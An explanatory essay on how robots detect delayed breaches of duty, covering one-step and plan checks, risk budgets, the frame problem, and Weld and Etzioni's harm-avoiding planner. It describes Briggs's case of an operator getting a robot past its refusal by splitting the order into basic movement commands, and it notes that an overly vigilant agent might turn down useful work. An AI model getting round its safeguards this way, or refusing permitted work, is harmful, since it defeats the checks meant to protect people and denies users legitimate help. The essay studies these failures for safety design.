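# How a robot can detect that its actions will breach a duty later on

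## Why an action with harmless immediate effects can still breach a duty

A delivery robot must not run into anyone, a kitchen robot must not leave a burner on, and a care robot must bring the medicine on time. Engineers often enforce such requirements with a test just before each action. The robot predicts what the action will change, and does not act if the change would break a rule. In navigation, the test is usually geometric. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the common standard as a ban on overlap between the robot's body and any obstacle.

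A robot can pass such a test at every step and still hurt someone or miss a deadline it could easily have met. The breach happens later, because of momentum, what other people do, or what the robot does next. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes the risks of long tasks as "often delayed and compositional", meaning that they appear late and result from combinations of steps.

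### States, actions and predictions

A state describes the world at one moment in as much detail as the task requires, such as where the robot is, how much charge it has, whether the burner is on and what time it is. An action takes the world from one state to the next, and its immediate effects are the differences between the two. Its downstream effects come later, through physical processes, other agents or the robot's own further actions. A plan is a sequence of actions.

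To check an action before taking it, the robot needs a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), the state may be a camera image, a compressed internal code, or a set of symbolic facts such as "the cup is on the table". *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for predictors that are at least partly learned, but rules that an engineer writes by hand can also predict the next state.

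The robot can also feed a predicted state back into the model and predict again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the robot encodes the current observation, picks an action with its policy (its rule for choosing actions), predicts the next state, and repeats. One such simulated run is called a rollout, and its horizon is the number of steps or the length of time it covers.

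*Deterministic State-Transition Systems* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest world models, the deterministic ones used in classical planning. In these models, nothing changes unless the robot acts, every action has one certain outcome, and the robot always knows the current state. No home meets all these conditions, but two of the five failures described below would occur even in one that did.

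### Four kinds of duty

A duty may require the robot to avoid an act, to avoid causing an outcome, to prevent an outcome, or to achieve something by a deadline. "Never give medication without asking the supervisor" forbids an act. "Do not knock anyone over" forbids an outcome, whatever movement causes it. "Stop the toddler from swallowing the button" requires the robot to intervene in something it did not start. "Bring the medicine by 18:00" sets a deadline.

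A robot that stands still will usually not cause an outcome, but it may fail to prevent one. The boundary between causing and failing to prevent is less firm than it looks. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) give the case of a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from an incision, and the patient later gets an infection. They argue that the robot caused the infection, and did not merely allow it, because it had taken on the task. They also hold a robot responsible only for what is reasonably foreseeable and within its abilities. Some such limit is necessary, since otherwise no amount of looking ahead would be enough. For example, a care robot that cannot climb stairs has no duty to prevent a fall on the second floor, though it may have a duty to call for help if it perceives one.

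Research on whether business processes comply with regulations defines exactly the duties that extend over time. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) gives each obligation a requirement, a trigger and a deadline, and a trace (a sequence of states) either satisfies or violates the obligation. Once the trigger holds, an achievement obligation requires at least one state to meet the requirement before the deadline passes, while a maintenance obligation requires every state in that interval to meet it. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) notes that prohibitions are often maintenance obligations.

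A single bad state breaches a maintenance obligation, so a robot that inspects the next state has at least a chance of detecting the breach in advance. With an achievement obligation, no state counts as a breach until the deadline, so the robot would find nothing wrong before then, even after its own actions had made the obligation impossible to meet.

### The one-step check and the plan check

Let f be the world model, so that f(s, a) is the state it predicts after action a in state s. Let F be the failure set, the states in which a duty is already breached. The one-step check is then:

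permit action a in state s if f(s, a) ∉ F

The plan check runs the same test along a whole sequence. Starting from the present state s₀, the robot computes each state from the one before it, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), up to the horizon H:

permit the plan a₀, a₁, …, a_{H−1} if sₜ ∉ F for every t from 1 to H

The two are identical when H = 1. This scheme can also handle deadlines if the state includes a clock and a record of what the robot has delivered. For example, if the robot must deliver medicine by 18:00, F contains every state in which the clock has passed 18:00 and the medicine is still on the tray.

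A robot can follow a ban on an act without predicting anything, by checking each action against a list of forbidden ones. Scheutz examines this approach in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. The robot skips any action on the list. If it then stands idle while someone needs help, the designer adds "do nothing" to the list. Eventually the robot faces a situation in which every option is on the list, and the rule gives no answer. Choosing the action that scores highest for the robot's task does not help, because that score may not reflect how badly anyone gets hurt. Scheutz concludes that small fixes are not enough and suggests, as one possibility, evaluating whole sequences of situations that extend into the future.

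### Five ways the one-step check fails

Physical processes continue after the robot has acted. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher 1997) describes a chain of household events that starts when someone toggles a light switch. The only direct effect is a change in the switch's position. But the light goes out, someone in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, the set implodes, and the fire alarm goes off. Whether a one-step check detects any of this depends on where the modeller ends the step. Thielscher's informal guideline is that one step should cover everything that happens until someone has the chance to intervene. The dark room is then part of the switch's immediate effect, while the implosion comes later, because someone could still have caught the chair.

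Even the effects within a single step are hard to list. If a switch belongs to n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, Thielscher calculates that a complete table of what happens when it is toggled needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries. Ten circuits would need 2,048. Thielscher instead records only the direct effect and then applies small causal rules, such as "closing switch one turns the light on if switch two is closed", until the world description is consistent again. A robot without such rules can mispredict even the next state.

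In Derajić's example, a car is moving so fast that neither braking nor steering can stop it from hitting a wall, even though the wall is still several metres away and a distance check passes. This state is unrecoverable because every remaining option leads to a breach, although none has happened yet.

The robot's own later actions can also turn a harmless step into a dangerous one. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of household planning in which one task is to microwave a slice of potato. A metal knife may be lying on the plate. Putting that plate into the microwave does no harm, but switching the microwave on with the knife inside does. This case is mild because a one-step check would still stop the robot before it switched the microwave on, provided its model includes the danger of heating metal. The robot would then need only the extra step of taking the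 knife out.

A burner left on is harder to detect because the danger comes from an action the robot never takes. Boiling a potato requires a lit burner, so turning it on is permissible. The robot can then drain the pot, serve the potato and stop work without turning the burner off. Checking only the actions it takes would reveal no problem until something caught fire. For this reason, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends checking safety throughout a task and again when it ends, including whether the robot has left appliances in a safe state. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest planner that Farag and colleagues tested, was prone to leaving hazards behind. Even after it had reviewed its own plans for hazards, 62% of its unsafe tasks were unsafe because of something it left behind at the end.

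An action may breach no duty when it is taken and still use up what a later duty needs. Suppose it is 17:30 and a care robot has 40% charge. It must deliver medicine at 18:00, and the delivery needs 30%. The floor is dirty, and vacuuming it would take 20 minutes and use 20% of the battery. That would leave 20%, and the charger restores only 10% an hour, so the robot could not deliver the medicine on time.

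| Time | If the robot vacuums first | If it waits on the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | 40%, starts vacuuming | 40%, starts charging |
| 17:50 | 20%, goes to the charger | 43.3% |
| 18:00 | 21.7%, cannot deliver | 45%, delivers |

The one-step check permits the vacuuming because the state it predicts for 17:50, with a clean floor, 20% charge and no medicine due yet, lies outside F. From there the robot would need an hour on the charger to get back to 30%, but it has only ten minutes until 18:00. Splitting the job into one-minute actions doesn't help, because each of them also passes the check. If the robot stops after 12 minutes, it has 28% charge, gains 3 points by 18:00 and can deliver the medicine. If it stops after 13 minutes, it reaches only 29.8% and cannot. The duty becomes impossible to fulfil shortly before 17:43, although nothing noticeable happens then.

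A plan check catches the problem only if it looks ahead as far as the deadline. A 20-minute lookahead would approve the vacuuming, just as the one-step check does. The robot could instead keep a reserve. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what makes physical AI systems dependable, advises that a robot take on a task only after counting the resources needed for safe recovery as well as those needed to finish the job. Reserving 30% for the medicine applies the same idea to a known duty. The robot then only has to check whether its next state would preserve that reserve, rather than look ahead to the deadline.

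The 12-minute margin raises the question of whether the robot may start vacuuming at 17:30, given that starting is harmless if it will stop in time. Moral philosophers disagree about similar cases involving people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), an ex-partner has invited you to a wedding. The best thing would be to go and be pleasant, but if you accept, you will in fact get drunk and ruin it. As *Probabilism* summarises the dispute, actualists hold that what you would freely do later makes a difference to what you ought to do now, and possibilists deny it. A plan check must either assume the best continuation open to the robot or simulate the policy the robot actually runs. The second is safer for a robot that tends to finish a floor once it has started.

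A robot's action can cause harm through the way a person or animal reacts to it. Scheutz imagines a cat sitting on a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot starts up, the cat takes fright, jumps off badly and sprains an ankle, although the action's immediate effect was only that the robot began to roll. In another of Scheutz's cases, a worker is about to dash past a warehouse robot when its obstacle avoidance reacts to the worker's approach with a sudden stop, and the worker runs into it. Here the safety check itself produces the harmful action. Scheutz presents both cases as hypothetical but not unlikely, and neither requires a faulty sensor or a bad rule. The robot doesn't predict what the cat or the worker will do next. Nor does it predict other exogenous events, meaning changes that it does not itself carry out, such as a visitor unplugging the charger or a child walking into the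 kitchen while the oven door is open.

Small risks, finally, add up. Suppose a robot accepts any action with at most a 1% chance of harm, such as carrying a hot drink past someone's chair, and takes 200 such actions a day. If every action sits at the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of a day without harm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one harm is therefore:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

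If a robot takes 200 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm passes 50% at the 69th action and reaches 87% by the end of the day. To keep the risk for the whole day at 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 1 in 20,000. The 87% figure assumes that accidents are independent. A worn gripper could concentrate them on a few bad days and leave more days without harm, but the average would still be two harms a day. A check that looks at each action separately cannot detect this problem, whatever threshold the designer picks, because the risk accumulates over the day. The robot needs a risk budget for the whole period, with each action's risk deducted from it.

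Errors of judgement accumulate in the same way. In CAPSafe, Farag and colleagues first asked nine language models, released in 2024 and 2025, to judge single household actions. Qwen3-32B did best, answering 92.6% correctly and recognising 91.8% of the unsafe actions. When it had to write complete plans for 243 household tasks, only about half of the plans were free of hazards, even with safety advice and worked examples in the prompt. Farag and colleagues conclude that models recognise dangers in isolation but struggle to enforce safety over long sequences. But part of that gap would appear even if the model recognised each hazard just as reliably when planning. The scenes contain 12 potential hazards on average, and a model that catches each one independently 91.8% of the time would avoid all 12 in only 36% of cases.

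Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions. Multiplying that rate across the steps of a plan would give about 91% hazard-free plans, but only 37% of its plans were hazard-free when the prompt contained no safety guidance. With guidance, examples and a round of self-review, the figure rose to 85%. Recognising that an action is dangerous when asked about it and planning around the danger unasked therefore seem to be different abilities.

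### Why designers still use short checks

Robots still use the one-step check because it is fast. A robot moving among people has to decide within fractions of a second, while the full calculation of which states still allow an escape can take seconds to minutes, Derajić reports, even for a robot described by only a few variables. Searching through plans takes no less computation, since ten possible actions at each step give 100,000 sequences over just five steps. Some controllers send commands so often that solving even a small optimisation problem for each one is a burden. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derived a direct formula to replace the optimisation.

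Short checks also depend less on an accurate world model. A rollout builds each prediction on the previous one, so errors can accumulate as the horizon grows, and a distant forecast may lead the robot to reject good plans or accept bad ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that collision reflexes, force limits and emergency brakes operate independently of the robot's general reasoning. Their whole response, from detection to action, must finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable, so a better forecast is useless if it arrives too late.

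Engineers can avoid part of the dilemma by doing some of the lookahead in advance. A control barrier function defines a set of safe states, and from every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the robot inside it. If the robot checks each command against the boundary of this set instead of the failure set, it only needs to look one step ahead, as long as the model holds. The car driving toward the wall fails this check while it can still brake. Derajić's method trains a neural network to learn these boundaries before deployment, so the robot only has to look them up.

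Filters of this kind choose each command from the current state alone, so a conflict that builds up over several seconds can end in an abrupt correction. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) calls them "myopic" for this reason. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) keeps the one-step safety condition as a hard limit and adds a learned estimate of how much correction will be needed later, so that the robot can adjust early, while its present command is still permissible. Over 100 starting positions in one simple collision-avoidance setting, this cut the total amount of correction by about half. That figure measures how much the filter changed the robot's intended course, not how many collisions it prevented.

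## The soda-can tower robot: a rule broken through basic movement commands

Every check described so far works only if the world model can predict the harm. Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), imagines a robot whose model can't predict it. The robot, M1, is in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours, and it knows who owns the cans of each colour. Its one rule is never to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away, and the operator owns all the others.

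Briggs made the rule this simple on purpose. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave morally, had concentrated on how a robot should make a moral judgment once it has the relevant facts. With a single rule about towers, that judgment is trivial. If M1 still misbehaves, Briggs argues, the fault must lie in the information it applies the rule to.

M1 obeys high-level orders and four basic ones: go straight, turn left, turn right and go backwards. When the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the tower. Its knowledge does not link driving forward to a tower falling over.

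Here, f(s, go straight) is a state in which M1 is a little further forward and the red tower is still standing. That state is outside the failure set F, so the one-step check permits the command. Checking a plan over more steps would not help, because the same model would predict a standing tower after every step.

### Why one more inference rule is not enough

It is easy to add the missing inference that going straight when a can tower is directly ahead destroys the tower. M1 could then explain the problem rather than just refuse. In an exchange Briggs sketches, the robot objects that going straight will knock down the red tower, and the operator, who had not thought of that, apologises.

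But the red tower might be hidden right behind a green one. M1 would correctly predict that the green tower will fall, which its rule permits, but it would also hit the red one. To avoid this, M1 has to keep track of objects it cannot currently see. M1 might also knock over a neighbouring tower that topples into the red one, so it needs to predict how a falling tower affects its neighbours.

Briggs expects the programmer's task to become a nightmare once M1 can also move towers, repaint them and throw objects. Repainting would be especially awkward because M1 identifies owners by colour. If it painted the red tower green, it might then treat the tower as the operator's and knock it down without detecting a breach of its rule.

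Briggs attributes the problem to the gap between what a series of actions can physically cause and what the robot can derive from its inference rules. Briggs adds that an operator can deceive the robot about the facts, so the robot has to judge people's beliefs and intentions as well as physical effects.

### Dennett's three robots

Briggs compares M1 to R1, a robot in a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). R1 learns that its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

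The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, can label implications as irrelevant and ignore them. The bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of those to ignore.

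Dennett argues that even perfect knowledge would not be enough to prevent failures like R1's, which did not come from missing facts about the bomb. If R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves, it would still have to find that fact among all the others before time ran out. He writes that a "walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time. He also doubts that people avoid such mistakes by planning especially well. They may instead remember stories of other people's blunders and check their progress often.

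### The frame problem and the ramification problem

Dennett says that all three robots suffer from the frame problem, a term with a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, it is the problem of describing in logic what an action changes without also having to list everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas, one for an object's colour after painting and one for its position after moving. If a robot paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot deduce that the object is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving changes an object's colour. The designer could add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N of them, or nearly 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties.

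The main logical answer is to assume that an action changes nothing except what its description implies. Ray Reiter's successor state axioms do this with one formula for each changeable property. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives their general form, which can be simplified to:

F(Do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Do(a, s) is the situation after action a. The formula means that property F holds there if the action makes it true (γ⁺), or if F held before and the action does not make it false (γ⁻). M1 has no command for rebuilding a tower, so its formula for whether tower t is standing could be:

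Standing(t, Do(a, s)) ≡ Standing(t, s) ∧ ¬[a = GoStraight ∧ Ahead(t, s)]

This formula implies that turning left or right leaves the tower standing, with no need for separate axioms. It also implies that going backwards leaves the tower standing, which is false if the tower is right behind M1. The default saves the designer from writing thousands of axioms, but if the designer forgets to specify an effect, the robot will predict that the effect won't happen. Dennett blames a similar assumption for R1's failure. R1's planned action had the intended effect on the battery, but R1 did not infer that the action would also move the bomb.

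The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as more or less solved. The broad problem is how an agent can limit its reasoning to what is relevant when almost anything could matter. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it, but it has no time to re-examine everything else it knows.

The spoon is also an example of the ramification problem, which is how to work out an action's indirect effects without listing them all in the action's description. The main answer in logic is to use small causal rules like Thielscher's, described earlier, because specifying which states are possible is not enough. In Thielscher's circuit, a light is on exactly when two switches are both closed. If the second switch is closed and someone closes the first, the light should come on. But the constraint would also be satisfied if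 the light stayed off and the second switch opened.

M1 would have the same trouble with a constraint such as "no tower stands in the path of a fallen one". When the green tower topples towards the red one, the constraint is satisfied whether the red tower falls or slides out of the way, so M1 needs a causal rule that the green tower's fall knocks down any tower within reach. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (1995) also argues for replacing constraints on states with causal laws. Someone still has to supply those laws, just as designers list effects by hand for Weld and Etzioni's planner, which checks whether each step added to a plan would cause harm.

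### The cost of checking every sequence

Even if a designer wrote down every relevant rule, M1 might end up like R1D1. Briggs expects a combinatorial explosion of ways an operator could misuse the robot. He gives the example of a robotic weapon that computes millions of them instead of defending against an attack.

Suppose M1 has six commands, the four movements plus "grasp" and "release", and checks every sequence of ten. There are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 such sequences, so at a millisecond each, the check would take nearly 17 hours. With only the four movements, there would be 1,048,576 sequences, and the check would take about 17 minutes.

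Many of these sequences lead to the same state, so M1 can save work by checking each state once instead of checking every sequence. In a room of 20 by 20 squares, with four directions to face and five towers that are either standing or fallen, there are at most 51,200 states. Trying all four movements in each state takes about 200,000 predictions. But this saving disappears if M1 can carry towers, because there are about ten trillion ways to place five towers on 400 squares.

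M1 does not need any of this to avoid the original accident. The operator gives one command at a time, so M1 only has to predict what that command will do. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes reasoning about the effects of actions as a polynomial problem, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and planning as a harder one. M1 would need to search if it chose its own route, or if a command could put it in a state it could not recover from, such as rolling too fast to stop.

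Briggs also discusses two proposals by the roboticist Ron Arkin that avoid exhaustive prediction. One lets an identified person override the robot's ethical module. An override would not have saved the red tower, since the operator was the one who gave the order. The other has the robot keep a count of its "guilt" and act more cautiously as the count rises, but it rises only after the robot learns of a violation.

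### Does the rule fail, or only the robot's knowledge?

Briggs concludes that the rule is fine and that M1's knowledge is at fault. We can test this by keeping the rule fixed and imagining that M1 predicts everything perfectly. If the rule forbids M1 from causing someone else's tower to fall, M1 now refuses to go straight, and Briggs is right. But if M1 stores the rule as a ban on the command "knock down", it could foresee the crash in detail and still drive on, because nobody has given that command. M1's behaviour in the story fits both versions of the rule. Briggs presumably means the first, since adding inference rules would not help with the second.

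Even then, the rule is incomplete for a robot that does not know everything. If there is a 5% chance that the red tower is hidden behind the green one, the rule does not settle whether M1 may knock down the green one. It sets no threshold for risk, and a robot that refused every action with any chance of harm could hardly move. Hutler and colleagues' proposed standard of reasonable foreseeability would probably excuse M1 if it had no way of detecting the hidden tower, but would not excuse it for toppling the green tower into a red one in plain view. The "go straight" accident is therefore a failure of knowledge, as Briggs argues, but a usable rule would also have to specify how much risk M1 may take and how carefully it must look first.

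### Whether learned common sense closes the gap

Briggs assumes that a programmer has to write the inference rules. An obvious reply today is that models trained on huge amounts of text, images and video have already learned that driving into a tower of cans knocks it over.

In 2024 this reply would have been weak, at least for indirect effects. When Handa and colleagues added indirect effects to their questions about simple planning domains, GPT-4o answered none of them correctly and o1-preview only 18.4%. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) had models update the state one action at a time, and DeepSeek-V3 then answered every question about the effects of actions correctly in four of seven such domains. The remaining errors across models included frame errors, such as changing a property that the action had not affected, and ramification errors, such as missing that a block is clear once the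 block on top of it is gone. But Wu and Liu described every action's effects in the prompt, so their results show that models can apply such rules when given them, and M1's problem was that it had never been given the rule.

Newer models still often fail to predict change. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on simulating an environment step by step. With reasoning enabled, they got the resulting state right in 99–100% of the steps that changed nothing, but in only 19–25% of those that changed something. The first figure is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on those steps.

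In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms directly. The model ranked first overall on a benchmark of 42 tasks, but it succeeded in only 2% of its attempts to build a tower, against 78.7% for the best specialised robot policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such failures come from missing physical knowledge or from limits of perception or the control interface.

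*LEAF* (2026) uses a design that could help separate them. In one of its tasks, a drawer closes on a spring and jerks the cabinet, which topples the bottles on top. The experimenters also test fresh agents told about the hidden cause. If these agents succeed where uninformed ones fail, the uninformed agents failed because they didn't know the cause, but if both fail, knowing it was not enough.

To answer Briggs, a model would have to predict the fall from the words "go straight" and the view ahead, without anyone mentioning the tower, and early enough for the robot to stop. Correctly answering a question about whether cans fall over if a robot hits them would not be enough, because Dennett's walking encyclopedia could do that. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) argues that a prediction should be judged by whether it preserves the physical consequences that decide success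 or failure, not by whether it looks realistic. By that standard, a lifelike video of M1 passing through the cans would be useless because it leaves out the fall.

A fair test would use pairs of rooms that differ only in whether the red tower stands in M1's path or beside it. M1 should refuse the command to go straight if the tower is in its path, and obey otherwise. The test needs both rooms because a robot that refused every command would also never break the rule. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, changing only how the objects were arranged. Robots mostly repeated the same movement even where it had become harmful, and models predicted the consequences barely better than chance, although people recognised the hazards easily.

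## Weld and Etzioni's planner: testing every step added to a plan for harm

Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) opens with two agents that cause harm while carrying out orders. A construction robot told to fill a pothole on a busy highway repairs the road but leaves its steamroller standing in the traffic, along with spilled oil and lumps of tar. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. M1 failed because it could not predict a crash. These two agents might have predicted every result of their actions and still done the same, because their orders did not mention the highway or the backups.

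The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, and outranks the duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a planner could check quickly. Scoring every outcome by how good or bad it is would turn planning into a search for the best plan, and in the worst case the agent would have to examine every possible plan. Requiring the agent to prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless would also take too much computation. Weld and Etzioni therefore limited harm to two kinds of condition that a designer writes down in advance.

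### dont-disturb and restore

Under the constraint dont-disturb(C), no step may create a new violation of condition C. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th of n actions, and let θ assign particular objects to the variables in C. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. Because of the "if", the agent does not have to correct violations that existed before it started. Suppose C is the condition that all of a user's files are protected from other readers, but one is already readable. The agent may leave that file as it is, but it must not expose any of the others.

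This also means dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary rules require a condition to hold over some period, and no general procedure can always tell whether a set of them is consistent.

The second constraint, restore(C), lets the agent break a condition temporarily. For a goal G, a plan satisfies it if, for every θ:

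if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

A condition marked restore must hold again after the last action unless the goal itself contradicts it. Under restore(compressed(f)), for instance, an agent may decompress files to search them but must compress them again afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. The agent therefore refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete protected files, but it will leave a file unpacked if it can't carry out an order otherwise.

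Neither constraint quite suits the pothole robot. A dont-disturb constraint on keeping the highway clear would stop it from bringing the steamroller. A restore constraint would allow the repair, but it would also let the robot leave the steamroller in traffic if the planner found no way to remove it, which is more serious than leaving a drawer open. The designer would have to include a clear highway in the goal of every road repair.

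### The violation test and the four repairs

Weld and Etzioni build on planners that work backwards from the goal. These planners find an action that achieves the goal, then look for actions that make the first one possible. They already check whether a new step would undo something another step needs, and Weld and Etzioni extend this check to harm.

Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects E with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the circumstances in which E would make C false. The result may be "always", "never" or a formula. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because making P false violates the constraint only when Q is also false.

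The disk agent works under this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Anything that starts out as a file must either remain a file or have a copy on tape. To free space, the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document and so has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file). The violation test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion does harm if the document has no copy on tape. The planner can then respond in four ways.

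The planner can *disavow* the effect if it was already true at the start. That isn't the case here, because paper.tex exists.

The planner can *confront* an effect that occurs only under some condition, by making sure the condition is false when the action runs. Deletion with rm is unconditional, so this does not help either. It would help with a command that deletes every file nobody has opened for 30 days, because the agent could open paper.tex first. Confronting would also prevent the damage from the knife in the microwave. If the description of switching on the microwave includes "when metal is inside, damage occurs", the planner adds the subgoal that no metal is inside.

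The planner can *evade* the harm by making sure that the formula from the violation test is false after the action. In this example, paper.tex must be on tape after rm runs. The planner uses regression to work out what must be true before rm runs for this to hold. Since rm does not change any tapes, the copy must already exist, so the planner adds an earlier step to archive the file.

Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that is already on tape. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

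The agent in the example therefore either archives the file before deleting it or leaves it alone. The test also covers harm that takes two steps. If the planner later considers erasing the tape, the test returns the condition under which erasing it would do harm, ¬isa(paper.tex, file), which is now true because the agent has deleted the original.

### What the test and the tidying cost

Testing an action against one constraint takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the length of the constraint in a standard logical form. Testing an action with ten effects against 50 four-term constraints therefore takes about 2,000 comparisons. The planner also avoids M1's combinatorial explosion of sequences, because it tests only the actions it is considering for its plan.

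The effect on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search. But it may also force the planner to look for much longer plans, or to search forever when no safe plan exists.

The planner considers restore constraints only once it has a safe plan for the goal. It then checks the plan's effects and adds a clean-up goal for each condition they break. Clean-up steps can create new messes, such as when wiping the counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests them too. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it gives up on that goal and goes on to the next.

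Planning the clean-up adds work only in proportion to the length of the original plan if actions are easy to reverse and the clean-up goals can be achieved in any order without undoing one another. Weld and Etzioni conjecture that most clean-up goals meet these conditions, and they found no failures in the cases they investigated, such as searching packed mail files and repacking them.

But suppose two actions would achieve the goal, and the planner chooses the one that makes a permanent mess. The clean-up fails, although the other action would have made no mess. The robot has not moved yet, so the mess is still avoidable, but the planner does not go back to change its choice. Letting it do so could mean searching every way of achieving the goal.

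Some losses are also a legitimate part of the job, such as the eggs broken to make an omelette. Weld and Etzioni suggest a further constraint, to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again require comparing all the plans.

### What the planner takes for granted

Weld and Etzioni state four assumptions on which the guarantee of safety depends. Three are standard in classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely, the outcome of every action is certain, and nothing changes except through the agent. The fourth is that each action's description lists everything the action changes.

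In the archived document example, a harmful deletion can pass the test if any of the first three assumptions fails. If the agent's records list paper.tex as being on tape but the tape is blank, the deletion passes. It also passes if archiving fails one time in a hundred, because archiving always works in the model. And if the user edits the document after the agent archives it, written.to.tape remains true in the model, so the deletion passes even though the tape holds an old version.

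The fourth assumption fails when moving one object topples another. Suppose a vase stands on a side table and the robot works under dont-disturb(intact(vase)). The listed effects of moving the table to the window are that the table is at the window and that it is no longer by the wall. Neither effect refers to the vase, so the violation test returns "never" for both. The planner adds the move, and when the robot pushes the table, the vase falls off and breaks.

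Suppose the designer adds the effect "when the vase is on the table, the vase is no longer intact". The test detects the conflict, and the planner confronts it by having the robot lift the vase off first. The action language allows one entry for all fragile objects on the table. But if the vase stands on a book that is on the table, it is not directly on the table, so the move passes the test again. A general rule that anything resting on a moving object moves with it would cover both cases. Weld and Etzioni exclude such rules to avoid the ramification problem, and admit that listing every change by hand is "unpalatable", though standard in planning research.

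*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for learning agents, cites Weld and Etzioni's work as an example of specifying safety constraints explicitly, and calls this approach labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to scale. That objection applies to the list of constraints. The vase breaks because of a gap in the list of effects, which a planner can still need even if it does without a list of constraints.

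Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, built such a planner. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. The planner receives a list of goals the animals might have, but no instruction that oil is bad, and looks for the plan that blocks the fewest goals. The direct route to the factory blocks three. The truck can reduce this to one by cleaning up some of the oil on the way, but finding that plan took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The planner still needs an action description that includes the oil. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the model can represent the relevant difference, such as whether a vase is broken.

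### Preventing harm that people do to themselves

Asimov's law also forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves. They consider it a primitive form of vigilance when a computer makes the user confirm a command to delete everything. They sketch an extension in which each constraint also specifies whose actions it covers. With "self", the agent is responsible only for its own actions. With "Sam", it would also tidy up after Sam and try to stop Sam from breaking any dont-disturb constraint, and with "everyone" it would do this for all agents.

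Weld and Etzioni raise three doubts about their proposal. The agent doesn't know what people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away something Sam needs, or start before Sam has finished. They also expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. Finally, in a complex world that it can't fully observe, the agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone is about to do something dangerous.

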